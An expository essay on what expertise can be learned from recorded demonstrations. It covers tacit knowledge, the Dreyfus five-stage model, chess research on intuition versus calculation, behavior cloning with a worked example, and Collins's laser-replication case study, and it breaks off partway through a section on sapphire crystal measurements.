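# What research on human skill says about learning expertise from demonstrations

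## What can be learned from a record of expert behavior

Most people learn to ride a bicycle by watching other people ride, trying it and falling off, and listening to someone explain how. *Bicycle Dynamics and Control* (Åström, Klein and Lennartsson, 2005) describes cycling as a skill that people often acquire with some difficulty and that then becomes subconscious. Watching shows learners the posture and the pedaling, and that riding is possible, while trying it lets them feel the wobble that follows a late correction. The paper advises anyone teaching a child to remind the child not to hold the handlebars too stiffly. When a moving bicycle leans, forces at the front wheel turn it toward the lean, which helps to bring the bicycle upright again, and a tight grip interferes with this turning. Children with learning difficulties find the advice hard to follow, because fear often makes the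 body stiffen involuntarily.

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have all studied how people acquire skills of this kind. Their evidence ranges from experts' own accounts, such as Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's five-stage model of learning, to controlled experiments on watching, practice and teaching. Engineers also train machines on recordings of skilled people, and a machine that has only the recording can learn only by watching. From here on, a *demonstration* is a record of an expert performing a task, consisting of situations and the expert's actions in them. *Practice* means the learner's own attempts at the task. *Feedback* is information about those attempts, either their results or a teacher's correction. An *explanation* is words or signs used to tell the learner why an action is right or what to attend to.

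### Knowing more than one can tell

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge a person uses in acting but does not, or cannot, put into words. Polanyi had given the standard examples in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist can ride perfectly well with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the knowledge is useless until they have learned to apply it to patients. Polanyi's explanation is that the cyclist attends to riding while relying on many small muscular acts, and she may be unable to identify what she knows only by relying on it. There is some experimental support for tacit knowledge. In work by Lazarus and McCleary that Polanyi describes in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), people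 briefly saw nonsense syllables and received an electric shock after certain ones. They soon showed signs of expecting the shock at the right syllables, but could not say which syllables those were. The experiment establishes that people can act on information they cannot report, but not how much of a surgeon's or a pilot's skill depends on such information.

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) distinguished *knowing that*, which is possessing a truth such as the distance between two towns, from *knowing how*, which is being able to do something well. He argued that no amount of knowing that produces knowing how. In his example, a strong chess player tells a weak opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another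 maxim about applying maxims would not help, since he would have to know how to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that maxims are useful to people who are still learning, and that experts in a discipline "can only show what they know". Philosophers have since argued over whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* warns that much of this recent work misunderstands Ryle. On either view, teachers still face the problem that a student can know all the maxims and play badly.

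Polanyi and Ryle wrote about the limits of what a teacher can say. A recording has different limits, and can contain knowledge that the expert would leave out of any explanation or would deny having. For example, to turn a bicycle left, a rider first turns the handlebars slightly to the right, which tips the bicycle to the left, and then steers into the lean. Few riders know that they do this. Wilbur Wright, who built bicycles before he built aircraft, asked dozens of riders how they turned left, and none got it all right at the first attempt. A sensor on the handlebars would record the initial movement to the right every time.

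Some tacit knowledge can be stated. Polanyi wrote that a cyclist balances by steering toward the side of the lean, along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the lean. His point was that nobody learns to ride by studying this rule, but an engineer can use it. In the simplest model that Åström and colleagues derive, steering in proportion to the lean keeps a bicycle up as long as the steering angle is more than $bg/V^2$ times the angle of lean, where $b$ is the distance between the wheels, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $V$ the speed. This is Polanyi's relation with the constants filled in. For wheels one meter apart, a lean of five degrees requires about two degrees of steering at 5 meters per second, and about eight degrees at half that speed. A rule that doesn't help a child learn to ride can be all that an autopilot needs, so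 conclusions about human learners may not apply to machines.

### Copying the record

In *behavior cloning*, a program is trained on demonstrations to predict the expert's action in each situation, without any practice of its own. *Behavioural Cloning*, a web page by a University of New South Wales group whose paper on learning to fly dates from 1992, describes the training data as a log of a person's actions and the situations that gave rise to them. The result is a *policy*, a rule that selects an action for each situation and is usually a trained program.

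Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, break the procedure into steps. Someone collects the pairs of situations and actions. The engineer then picks a form for the policy, for example a neural network, whose behavior depends on a set of adjustable numbers. Next comes a measure of how badly the policy's choices match the expert's, and finally a computer adjusts the numbers until the mismatch is as small as it can make it. One common way to do this is to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

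$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_{\theta}(u_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded pairs, $x_i$ is the situation in pair $i$, and $u_i$ is the action the expert took. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, and $\pi_{\theta}(u_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the policy with those numbers gives to action $u_i$ in situation $x_i$. The sign $\sum$ adds the logarithms of these probabilities over all the pairs, and $\arg\max$ picks out $\hat{\theta}$, the value of $\theta$ that makes the sum largest. This value also makes the product of the probabilities largest, so the formula selects the policy that gives the expert's whole sequence of choices the highest probability.

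Six invented pairs from a cyclist's ride show how it works. The policy can choose among five actions: steer sharply left, slightly left, straight, slightly right or sharply right. Before training, it gives each action the same probability.

| Pair | Situation | Rider's action | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | upright | straight | 1/5 | 1 |
| 2 | leaning left | slightly left | 1/5 | 2/3 |
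| 3 | leaning right | slightly right | 1/5 | 1 |
| 4 | leaning left | slightly left | 1/5 | 2/3 |
| 5 | upright | straight | 1/5 | 1 |
| 6 | leaning left | sharply left | 1/5 | 1/3 |

The untrained policy has a 1 in 15,625 chance of producing the rider's six actions, and the sum in the formula is −9.66. After training, the chance is 4 in 27, about 15 percent, and the sum is −1.91. No policy that uses only the lean can do better, because the rider met a left lean three times and steered slightly left twice and differently once. If $p$ is the probability of steering slightly left, those three pairs contribute $2\log p + \log(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 2/3$. A policy that always steered slightly left would give the sixth action a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so maximizing the sum rules out that policy.

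Real demonstrations contain far more situations than a table of fractions can hold, and many occur only once, so the policy has to treat similar situations alike. Gammelli and colleagues note that the model must be flexible enough to capture what the expert does, but not so flexible that it fits the chance details of one log.

Two other training methods let the program act for itself. In one, *interactive imitation*, the program follows its own policy, and the expert supplies the right action for the situations the program reaches. A prominent version, DAgger, adds these pairs of situations and actions to the earlier data, retrains the policy and repeats the cycle. The expert therefore has to remain available, whereas behavior cloning needs only a finished record.

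In *reinforcement learning*, a program acts, receives a score and adjusts its behavior to score higher, with no expert to copy. It can therefore discover actions that no expert took, but someone has to write a scoring rule that captures the aim, and the trial and error may be expensive or dangerous.

### What a record may lack

Suppose the sixth action in the table, which looks like a slip, was correct because the rider had slowed down. A slow bicycle needs sharper steering for the same lean, so the rider was right all six times, but the log has no column for speed. Speed is here a *missing cue*, information the expert used that the record does not contain. If the log included speed, a policy could give each of the six actions a probability of 1. Without it, a policy that picks the most likely action will steer too gently whenever the bicycle is slow. Adding the column is simple for anyone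 who knows which one to add, but tacit knowledge makes that hard to know because the expert may be unable to name the cue. Polanyi recounts how Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognized the man only when he saw a film of him walking. Fuchs evidently needed something in the way the man moved, which the photographs did not show.

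Even a log that measures everything relevant can have *missing situations*, which the learner will meet but the expert never entered during the recording. Gammelli and colleagues point out that a program that has only copied a driver's usual routes across a city can fail at an intersection she never visited. Some situations are missing because the expert is skilled. A good cyclist corrects a lean early, so her log contains no example of a steep one. The copying program is a little less exact, so it lets the lean grow until it has no example to follow. This is *compounding error*, in which a small mistake leads to unfamiliar situations where further mistakes become more likely. Mathematicians have put bounds on the resulting damage.

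A cyclist rides a meter out from a row of parked cars because a door might open. The log records her position on the road, which would be the same if she were avoiding broken glass in the gutter or getting ready to turn. *Missing reasons* are the causes, goals and rejected alternatives behind an action, which the action alone does not show. They matter little as long as the street stays the same, but a great deal on a street without parked cars, where a learner copying her has to decide whether to keep the same position. Inverse reinforcement learning methods try to infer the expert's goal from demonstrations. Gammelli and colleagues describe the basic obstacle, which is that several different scoring rules can make the same behavior the best one, and the right rule cannot be identified from the demonstrations alone. More varied demonstrations would rule out some of these rules, but it would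 take experiments to find out how many.

A gardener prunes her roses in February and finds out in June whether she cut them well. A recording made in February has *missing results*, meaning that it shows which actions she took but not how well they turned out. The formula for behavior cloning has no term for results, so it gives a bad cut the same weight as a good one. If someone has scored the demonstrations, an engineer can rank them and train only on the best, which is one of the methods in Gammelli and colleagues, but without scores the copy depends on the expert having been right.

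A learner may come to know things that the record leaves out. Polanyi thought that all teaching leaves something for the pupil to discover by his own effort, and a program with enough varied examples might fill some gaps in a comparable way. Ryle gives a reason to doubt that it would fill them all. He distinguished drill, which gets a circus seal to perform its tricks, from training, which teaches a recruit to judge his own shooting and to recognize and correct his mistakes. On his account, good training consists of exercises, corrected by criticism and inspired by examples and precepts, and a recording supplies only the examples. *An Example of the Good Life*, in the London Review of Books, summarizes Polanyi's view that an apprentice cook or carpenter learns by watching and doing, but this does not show how much each contributes. Which parts of expertise can be learned from a recording,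 and which need practice, feedback or explanation?

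## Experts' own reports and the five stages of the Dreyfus model

People who have learned a difficult skill can often describe how the task looked to them at different points. Stuart Dreyfus, an applied mathematician, and his brother Hubert, a philosopher, built a theory of learning on such descriptions at the University of California, Berkeley. The US Air Force paid for the work, and many of its examples come from flying. In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) argued that learners depend less on abstract principles and more on concrete experience as they improve. They believed this reversed the accepted view, which they traced to the psychologist Jean Piaget. Their theory covers only "directed" learning, in which the learner has an instructor or a manual. People can also learn by imitation and trial and error, as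 babies do, but the brothers considered this far less efficient, and it is dangerous in an aircraft.

### From rules to intuition

An instructor begins by breaking the task into *features* that a beginner can recognize without experience of the task, and gives the *novice* rules that connect these features to actions. The novice pilot reads the cockpit instruments and moves the controls accordingly. The novice chess player adds up a fixed value for each piece, and the novice in a foreign language follows phonetic rules to produce noises that still seem meaningless. Feedback at this stage brings the novice's behavior into line with the rules.

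The learner reaches *competence* after coping with many real situations and beginning to recognize *aspects*, recurring patterns that are meaningful to someone with experience. A competent pilot can see that the plane is "verging on stall conditions", and a competent chess player can see that a position is overextended. The language learner now hears phrases instead of noises. An instructor can state principles, which the brothers call *guidelines*, in terms of aspects. Guidelines are no use to a novice, who cannot yet see what they refer to, and they treat all aspects as equally important.

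At the *proficiency* stage, the performer sees a whole situation in terms of a goal, so some aspects seem more important than others. A pilot intent on landing attends to his height and to the angle between the plane's nose and its path, and ignores the ground beyond the far end of the runway. If the approach goes badly and he considers circling for another attempt, that ground becomes crucial. The performer chooses an action using a *maxim*, a memorized principle that takes account of how much each aspect matters. At this stage, the language learner can combine phrases into sentences that describe a situation or make a request.

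A performer who reaches *expertise* has met so many situations that each new one normally calls up a suitable response without his consulting a principle. *Situated judgment* is deciding what matters and what to do from the particulars of a case, without applying a general rule. Pilots told the Dreyfus brothers that they no longer felt they were flying an airplane, only that they were flying. An expert pilot who suddenly reflects on what he is doing flies worse and feels, disconcertingly, that he is controlling a complicated machine. *Mastery*, which adds no further mental capacity, consists of periods of absorption in which the expert stops monitoring his own performance and does even better than usual.

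The brothers summarized the model in a table of four mental functions, each of which has a primitive and a sophisticated form.

| Mental function | Novice | Competent | Proficient | Expert | Master |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recollection | Non-situational | Situational | Situational | Situational | Situational |
| Recognition | Decomposed | Decomposed | Holistic | Holistic | Holistic |
| Decision | Analytical | Analytical | Analytical | Intuitive | Intuitive |
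| Awareness | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring | Absorbed |

One function changes at each step. Four functions with two forms each could combine in 16 ways, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus hold that each change depends on the ones above it in the table, and only five combinations satisfy that condition. The number five therefore follows from their choice and ordering of the functions. A student who decided intuitively while still seeing each situation as a set of separate parts would be a counterexample to the model. In the experiment Polanyi described, people learned to expect a shock after certain syllables without ever having had a rule. They are not a counterexample, because nobody was instructing them and the model covers only directed learning.

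### Later versions and the role of emotion

The brothers renamed the stages in their 1986 book, *Mind over Machine*, and Stuart kept the new names in a later summary, *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004). The boundaries between the stages also changed.

| What the learner does | Stage in 1980 | Stage in 1986 and 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies rules to features | Novice | Novice |
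| Recognizes aspects | Competence | Advanced beginner |
| Chooses a plan, which settles which aspects matter | Proficiency | Competent |
| Sees at once which aspects matter, then works out what to do | Proficiency | Proficient |
| Sees at once what to do | Expertise | Expert |
| Stops monitoring and becomes absorbed | Mastery | No separate stage |

The term "maxim" also moved, and in 2004 it covers the principles an advanced beginner uses, such as changing up a gear when the engine sounds as if it is racing. The 2004 table has different rows and columns from the 1980 table, and two things change at once in most steps from one stage to the next. The 1980 report had itself grown out of an earlier three-stage scheme, to which the brothers had later added a fourth stage. If learners passed through five distinct states, one would expect successive descriptions to agree on where each state begins.

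The largest addition is emotion. Dreyfus describes the competent learner as overwhelmed because he now recognizes more aspects of a situation than he can attend to. He has to pick a plan, and no manual can tell him which one suits each situation, since there are more situations than anyone could list. A novice can blame a rule that fails, but the competent learner feels responsible for his plan because he chose it himself. A chess player at this level feels euphoria when an attack works and feels a mistake in the pit of his stomach. On this account, the learner improves through these feelings. Good and bad outcomes strengthen some ways of seeing a situation and weaken others, much as rewards do in reinforcement learning, and finer discriminations gradually replace the learner's rules. Dreyfus advises going over a performance move by move, without analyzing it, and letting the mistakes sink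 in.

Dreyfus's evidence is Patricia Benner's research on student nurses. She found that trainees who did not stay emotionally involved stopped developing and eventually burned out. The same pattern would appear if trainees who were doing badly lost interest, and it is hard to separate the two explanations using interviews. If Dreyfus is right, watching demonstrations alone should not take a person past competence, because someone who has only watched has made no choices and faced no consequences.

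### Learning to recognize an aspect

According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, a learner can be taught to recognize an aspect only through well-chosen examples, never by having recurring features pointed out. A driving instructor could describe a racing engine as loud and high-pitched, but a truck and a small car differ in how loud they get. A driver who has heard a few engines race will do better than one who has memorized the description.

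The brothers explain this by saying that the brain stores the example itself, organized so that similar cases will later bring it to mind. They grant that the brain could in principle store abstract rules about features instead, but they reject this alternative because they know of no experimental evidence for it. This is a weak basis for the word "only", since the 1980 report contains no experiment comparing students who learned from examples with students who learned from lists. Knowing what the brain stores also wouldn't settle how best to teach, because a learner might need examples and still learn faster from them if someone said what to listen for.

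In a rival account, Fernand Gobet, a psychologist who studies chess, and his colleague Philippe Chassy hold that expert knowledge consists largely of *chunks*, small familiar patterns that a person perceives as units. Some frequent chunks grow into *templates*, larger patterns with slots for details that vary. Gobet argues in *Three views on expertise* (2017) that instructors can therefore divide the material into small pieces and teach them in order, from simple to complex. The Dreyfus model implies that this will fail above the level of competence, and that learners have to face whole, real tasks.

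If the Dreyfuses are right that people learn aspects from examples, a recording of an expert contains the right kind of material, but it does not show which examples to study. A flight log covers hours of uneventful cruising and perhaps a few seconds near a stall, and nothing in it marks those seconds as the important ones.

### Where the descriptions came from

In *Ways of the Hand* (1978), David Sudnow, an ethnographer by training, gave a detailed account of learning to improvise jazz. He described how the sound patterns he played changed in meaning and organization over time. Dreyfus and Dreyfus transferred his stages to second-language learning because they expected more readers to be familiar with it. Their remarks about language learners therefore adapt what one musician noticed about himself. Sudnow's account is good evidence that such changes can happen, but one pianist's experience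 cannot show that learners in general go through them in the same order.

The chess material came from Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist who first published his results in 1946. De Groot asked players to think aloud while they looked for the best move in an unfamiliar position. He expected grandmasters to look further ahead and consider more moves than amateurs, but found only small differences. Grandmasters stood out because they noticed promising moves within seconds. According to Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, de Groot said that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood more of a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Strong players could also reproduce a position almost perfectly after a brief look. These results support the model's claim that experts quickly see what matters, and they are much better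 evidence than Sudnow's memoir because de Groot gave players of different strengths the same problems. But his players also calculated a great deal, which is harder to reconcile with the model.

For flying, the brothers used instruction manuals and interviews with pilots. They do not say how many pilots they interviewed or what they asked. A manual shows what instructors tell beginners, so it can support the description of the novice, but it does not show what happens in the mind of a pilot with twenty years of experience.

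Benner applied the model to nursing in *From Novice to Expert* (1984) and in later studies with Christine Tanner and Catherine Chesla. They mainly had small groups of nurses tell stories from their own practice, but they also observed nurses at work. Gobet and Chassy, in *Towards an alternative to Benner’s theory of expert intuition in nursing*, credit this research with describing how nurses progress from slow, hesitant work to fast, fluid work, and with taking emotion seriously when most research on expertise did not. Their first main criticism of the evidence is that the researchers assigned nurses to stages by years of experience and supervisors' judgments, neither of which reliably indicates skill. Their second is that Benner's list of expert abilities includes many that require explicit knowledge, such as giving the rationale for a procedure or getting a physician to respond in time.

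Gobet and Chassy also see a paradox in using group interviews to collect expert knowledge if that knowledge cannot be put into words. This seems a little unfair to Benner, because a nurse who cannot state the rule she followed may still be able to say what the patient looked like, what she did and what happened next, and a listener can learn from the case. The more serious problem is that researchers divide the nurses into groups in advance. If the groups then describe their work differently, this shows that nurses change with experience, but not that they change in steps.

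### Why the Dreyfuses distrusted the laboratory

Dreyfus and Dreyfus expected readers to object that experts' own reports are less objective than a controlled experiment. They replied that experiments often remove the thing they are meant to study. The Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler and the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty had argued that an artificial task removes the familiar setting in which a person's experience is useful. People then respond to isolated elements because they have nothing else to respond to, and the experimenter concludes that all perception and skill are made of isolated elements.

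The brothers' best example is a study of judges by Konečni and Ebbesen. When judges set bail and passed sentence in the laboratory, they followed published guidelines. When the researchers unobtrusively observed the same judges in their own courtrooms, the judges relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers. An experimenter with only the laboratory data would have been wrong about how judges decide.

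The example is good, but it also counts against interviews. A judge who follows the formal rules because he knows a psychologist is studying him may well say he follows them when a psychologist interviews him. Konečni and Ebbesen learned what judges did by watching them in court, which is closer to recording a demonstration than to collecting a self-report.

The brothers did accept experiments that helped their case. They describe one in which 24 people were asked which of four envelopes they needed to turn over to check the rule that every sealed letter had a fivepenny stamp. Twenty-two correctly chose the sealed envelope and the one with a fourpenny stamp, but only seven solved the same problem when it used arbitrary symbols. This shows that familiar content helps people to reason, which has no bearing on whether experts perform without reasoning.

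### Do chess masters calculate?

In *Mind over Machine*, the Dreyfus brothers wrote that when things are going normally, experts don't solve problems or make decisions but "do what normally works". Dreyfus went further in 2004, saying that the expert normally "does not even think". In a 2018 article on the future of expertise research, Gobet objected that this contradicts the evidence from chess, where de Groot and many later researchers had found that strong players search through possible moves and replies.

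Stuart Dreyfus and the philosopher B. Scot Rousse called this a caricature in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet’s (2018) “The Future of Expertise”* (2018). They pointed to the book's section on "deliberative rationality", which concerns the expert who is unsure what to do. It describes a chess master who senses an opportunity, works through a sequence of moves and then judges the resulting position intuitively. They also cited a 1982 paper in which Stuart Dreyfus discussed de Groot's findings. He argued there that looking ahead works in chess because a future position is as complete and meaningful to the player as the present one, which is not true of decisions in most other fields. He added that strong masters still play at expert level with ten seconds a move, so the calculation cannot be crucial.

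Gobet (2018), in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, points out that the same pages of the book say an expert's deliberation "does not require calculative problem solving", and that an expert who calculates consciously drops to the level of a novice or, at best, a competent performer. The book thus says both that experts calculate in difficult cases and that they don't, without indicating when each applies. Gobet also denies that de Groot tested only unusual cases. One of de Groot's three positions was so ordinary that several players remarked on its similarity to openings they knew, and the players searched in that position too.

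Gobet has the stronger argument about the book, and de Groot's transcripts rule out the claim that experts don't think when facing an ordinary position. The weaker claim that masters calculate but gain little from it could still be true. Testing it requires taking away their time to calculate and measuring how much worse they play.

The Dreyfuses tried this informally with Julio Kaplan, an international master. Kaplan added up numbers read aloud at about one per second while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master, and he more than held his own. But because he was the stronger player, the results would show a decline only if it was large enough to cancel his advantage. Gobet and Chassy cite controlled experiments, published by Robbins and colleagues in 1995, in which similar distractions made players substantially worse.

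Other studies compared fast and slow games. Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) reported that masters chose moves about as well in five seconds or so as in about two minutes, while weaker club players did worse with less time. However, two grandmasters had rated the moves by eye, and their ratings did not distinguish masters from club players even in the slow games. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) examined Garry Kasparov's results when, as world champion, he played several strong opponents at once and had little time for each. He performed only slightly below his tournament standard.

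Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess program instead of human judges. According to the abstract in Chabris, *Selected Publications*, they compared hundreds of slow and rapid games by the same 23 grandmasters, who had about three minutes a move in slow games and less than 30 seconds in rapid ones. A blunder was generally a move that the program scored at least one and a half pawns below its own choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games and 6.85 in rapid ones, an increase of about 36 percent. For a player whose games last 45 moves, that is one blunder every 4.4 slow games or every 3.2 rapid games.

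Chabris and Hearst regarded this as a substantial loss. Gobet thought it could equally count as a small one, since the players had lost more than five-sixths of their thinking time. He argued that the loss should have been greater if skill came mainly from search. This assumes that six times as much search should help far more than it evidently did, and he acknowledged that nobody had a numerical prediction to compare with the result. He also noted that a count of blunders misses the small errors that decide many games between grandmasters. The count also depends on the program used to check the games. *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game* (Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic, 2010) used a stronger program on the same rapid games and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves.

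A rapid game is a poor test of pure intuition, because half a minute is enough to calculate several variations. *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) reports Chang and Lane's finding that even at five minutes per player for a whole game, stronger players search more than weaker ones and sometimes spend over a minute and a half on a single move. This finding also weakens the argument based on games played at five or ten seconds a move, if those figures are averages.

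In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) examined how thinking affects a single decision. They gave players up to five minutes for each position and compared the first move each player mentioned with the move finally chosen. On complex positions, players of every strength tended to improve on their first idea. The quality of the first move accounted for 7.8 percent of the variance in the players' skill, and that of the final move for 15.2 percent. So better players had better first ideas, and their thinking afterward separated them further from the rest. Chassy and colleagues object that players usually take a couple of minutes to orient themselves before they name a move, so even the first move is partly a product of thought. If so, the experiment understates how much thinking contributes.

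Chassy and colleagues gave 63 players much less time, showing them each of 56 chess positions for five seconds. The players included one of the few people ever rated above 2800 on the Elo scale, where 2000 marks an expert. They judged each position on a seven-point scale from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White, and the researchers compared their judgments with a program's. The average error was 1.58 points for the weakest group, the candidate masters, and 1.17 for the world-class players. Elo rating accounted for 44 percent of the variance in error, so the accuracy of a five-second judgment differs a great deal between good players and the very best.

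It is also far from a full understanding. The positions were spread evenly over the seven answers, so someone who knew nothing about chess and always answered "equal" would have had an average error of 1.71. The candidate masters' average error was barely lower than that, and the best players in the world had an error about a third lower. Some of the remaining error may come from the way people use such a scale, since players did worst when one side was clearly winning.

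The same experiment bears on whether experts perceive a position as a whole. Average error rose from 1.31 on positions with about 16 pieces to 1.50 on positions with about 25. Chassy and colleagues treat this as evidence that experts use chunks, which take longer to assemble on a crowded board. They also count it against the Dreyfuses, who they think must predict no difference. The Dreyfuses need not accept that prediction. Crowded positions vary more, so a player has seen fewer close matches to any one of them and would also find it harder to recognize as a whole.

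Recent studies of professional games give intuition only qualified support. Neuroscience News reports that professionals' faster moves tend to be their better ones, even after allowing for time pressure and the complexity of the position. But players decide how long to think, and they think longest when they are in difficulty. Silicon Canals points this out and describes a 2026 study of 20 grandmasters, including seven world champions, in which serious time pressure made the same players more likely to blunder. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) found that less skilled players were more vulnerable in tactical positions than in strategic ones, especially when they had to choose quickly.

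The weaker Dreyfus claim therefore holds only in part. Masters play well with little time to calculate, but they play better with more. This matters for teaching chess from game records, which list the moves the masters made but not the lines they examined and rejected. Those lines are missing reasons, in the sense introduced earlier, and they are missing most often where the master had to think hardest.

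### Stages or gradual change

Medical schools adopted the model despite this dispute. In 2025, *Skill progression models in emergency medicine training* found that it was still the most cited theory in its field, but noted that it gives teachers no concrete guidance on how closely to supervise a trainee at each stage. In *The Dreyfus model of clinical problem-solving skills acquisition*, Peña (2010) accepts that the model may partly explain how people acquire some skills, but doubts that it can explain clinical skills, in which implicit and explicit knowledge constantly interact. For example, a physician may recognize pneumonia from the doorway and then have to work out whether the usual antibiotic is safe with the patient's other drugs. Peña also warns against the idea that experts work from intuition and not from reason. This warning fits the chess results, though a wrong first impression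 does more harm in medicine than in chess.

For the stages to be more than convenient labels, learners would have to change quickly between long periods of stability, and several abilities would have to change together. Gobet and Chassy point out that psychologists who study children have found this very hard to establish. Doing so requires many measurements and special mathematics for detecting sudden transitions, and nobody had collected such data on nurses. Benner stressed that a nurse can be fluent in one kind of work and much less so in another, which suggests that stages describe performances rather than people. If so, it makes little sense to ask how long a nurse takes to become proficient.

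Dreyfus classes chess masters as proficient and grandmasters as experts, so the players in the five-second experiment spanned the boundary between his last two stages. Their errors fell steadily as their ratings rose, by about 0.07 points for every 100 Elo points, and the averages for all four groups lie within about 0.05 points of a straight line, with no sign of a jump. But the researchers were not looking for one, and they compared different people at a single time. If each player made a sudden leap at a different rating, the averages would still form a smooth line. Only repeated tests of the same learners over years could distinguish gradual change from sudden leaps. Until someone runs those tests, gradual change is the simpler assumption. The Dreyfuses also moved their own boundaries between 1980 and 1986, which gives some further reason to prefer it.

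### What experts can report about themselves

In 2011 the philosopher Barbara Montero and the chess master Cory Evans published an account of how chess players think that is nearly the opposite of the Dreyfus account. It is based partly on Evans's recollections. As Gobet summarizes it, they hold that experts follow rules consciously, can justify their moves and are not radically mistaken about what goes on in their minds during a game. Kaplan and Evans were both strong players, and if their experiences point to different conclusions, more testimony of the same kind will not settle whether good moves simply appear or follow from reasons.

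Experts can also be wrong about where they are looking. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave chess experts a position with a familiar solution and a better, unusual one. All the players found the familiar solution, and the researchers then asked them to look for a better one. The players sincerely said they were doing so, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking back at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had.

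Experts' reports can still be useful evidence. De Groot's players spoke while they were choosing a move, and a player who says aloud that the knight takes, the queen takes back and the rook is then undefended has clearly calculated those moves. Gobet regards thinking aloud as fairly reliable evidence in many fields, though less so for fast actions and for skills that depend on seeing shapes and positions. Reasons given afterward are less trustworthy, because the expert may be constructing them on the spot. An expert's failure to mention a step is the weakest evidence, and the Dreyfus model depends heavily on it. Pilots who say that they are simply flying show that they are not aware of following rules, but they cannot tell whether their brains are comparing the airspeed with a limit.

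## Case studies and interviews on what experts leave unsaid

Experts may not notice when they leave out a step, but other people can find out by trying to do the job from the expert's account. Physicists suit this test because they publish accounts of their equipment, and it is usually clear whether a copy works. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a new type of laser. He later studied a measurement on sapphire crystals in a similar way. Other researchers have filmed surgeons teaching and counted the steps the surgeons left out.

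### Copying a laser

The TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser uses carbon dioxide at ordinary atmospheric pressure. It needs an even electrical discharge through the gas, but at that pressure electricity tends to jump across in a single arc. In 1968 a Canadian defense laboratory solved the problem with pulses too short for an arc to form, and it kept the laser secret until 1970. Most of the cost was for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would have had, so a lack of equipment probably doesn't explain most of the later failures to build one. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

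Nobody Collins interviewed had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several laboratories had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or a transfer of staff. Many failed after a first visit and had to go back or phone with questions. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

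In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives an example of what the written accounts left out. A circuit diagram shows a wire between a large capacitor and the laser's top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. People working from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. A long wire has high *inductance*, meaning it resists sudden changes in current, so the laser would not work. People who had visited a successful laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, so they built a frame too.

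Some of them copied the short wire without knowing that it mattered. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, doubts that this is tacit knowledge, because nobody seems to have known anything about the wire and its length was just copied with the rest. The objection to the label is fair, but a detailed film of the apparatus would still have shown the short wire, just as a sensor on the handlebars records a movement that cyclists don't know they make. But copying what is visible does not always work. One British group built what they believed was an exact duplicate of a working laser, could not get it to operate and gave up.

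Laboratories could also mislead each other by being too precise. One supplied equations for the curved surface of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very accurately, which another laboratory found impossible to do. A second British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had built a working laser with lengths of aluminum banister rail. Collins estimates that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other. This knowledge was not hard to put into words, but the laboratory that needed it did not know whom to ask, and the British universities saw one another as competitors.

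Competition makes the failures harder to interpret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that scientists publish enough to prove they have done something but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other physicists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and a visitor who did not know that the wire mattered would not have asked about it. In 1974 Collins described the early articles as little more than claims to have got there first, but in the 2021 interview he says that the journals contained "very good information" on building the laser. If the 1974 description is right, some laboratories may have failed because scientists held back details that they could have written down.

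Collins found the laboratories by asking each one for the names of others. This method could have missed an isolated group that had succeeded using only the journals, so he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked research grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work. He found no such group.

### Measuring the quality of sapphire

A crystal's *quality factor*, or Q, measures how slowly its ringing dies away after it is set vibrating. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University led by Vladimir Braginsky reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million, despite attempts at several universities, including Stanford and Glasgow.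 The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so the ringing would take about 37 minutes to fall by half with a Q of 400 million, and less than five minutes with a Q of 50 million.

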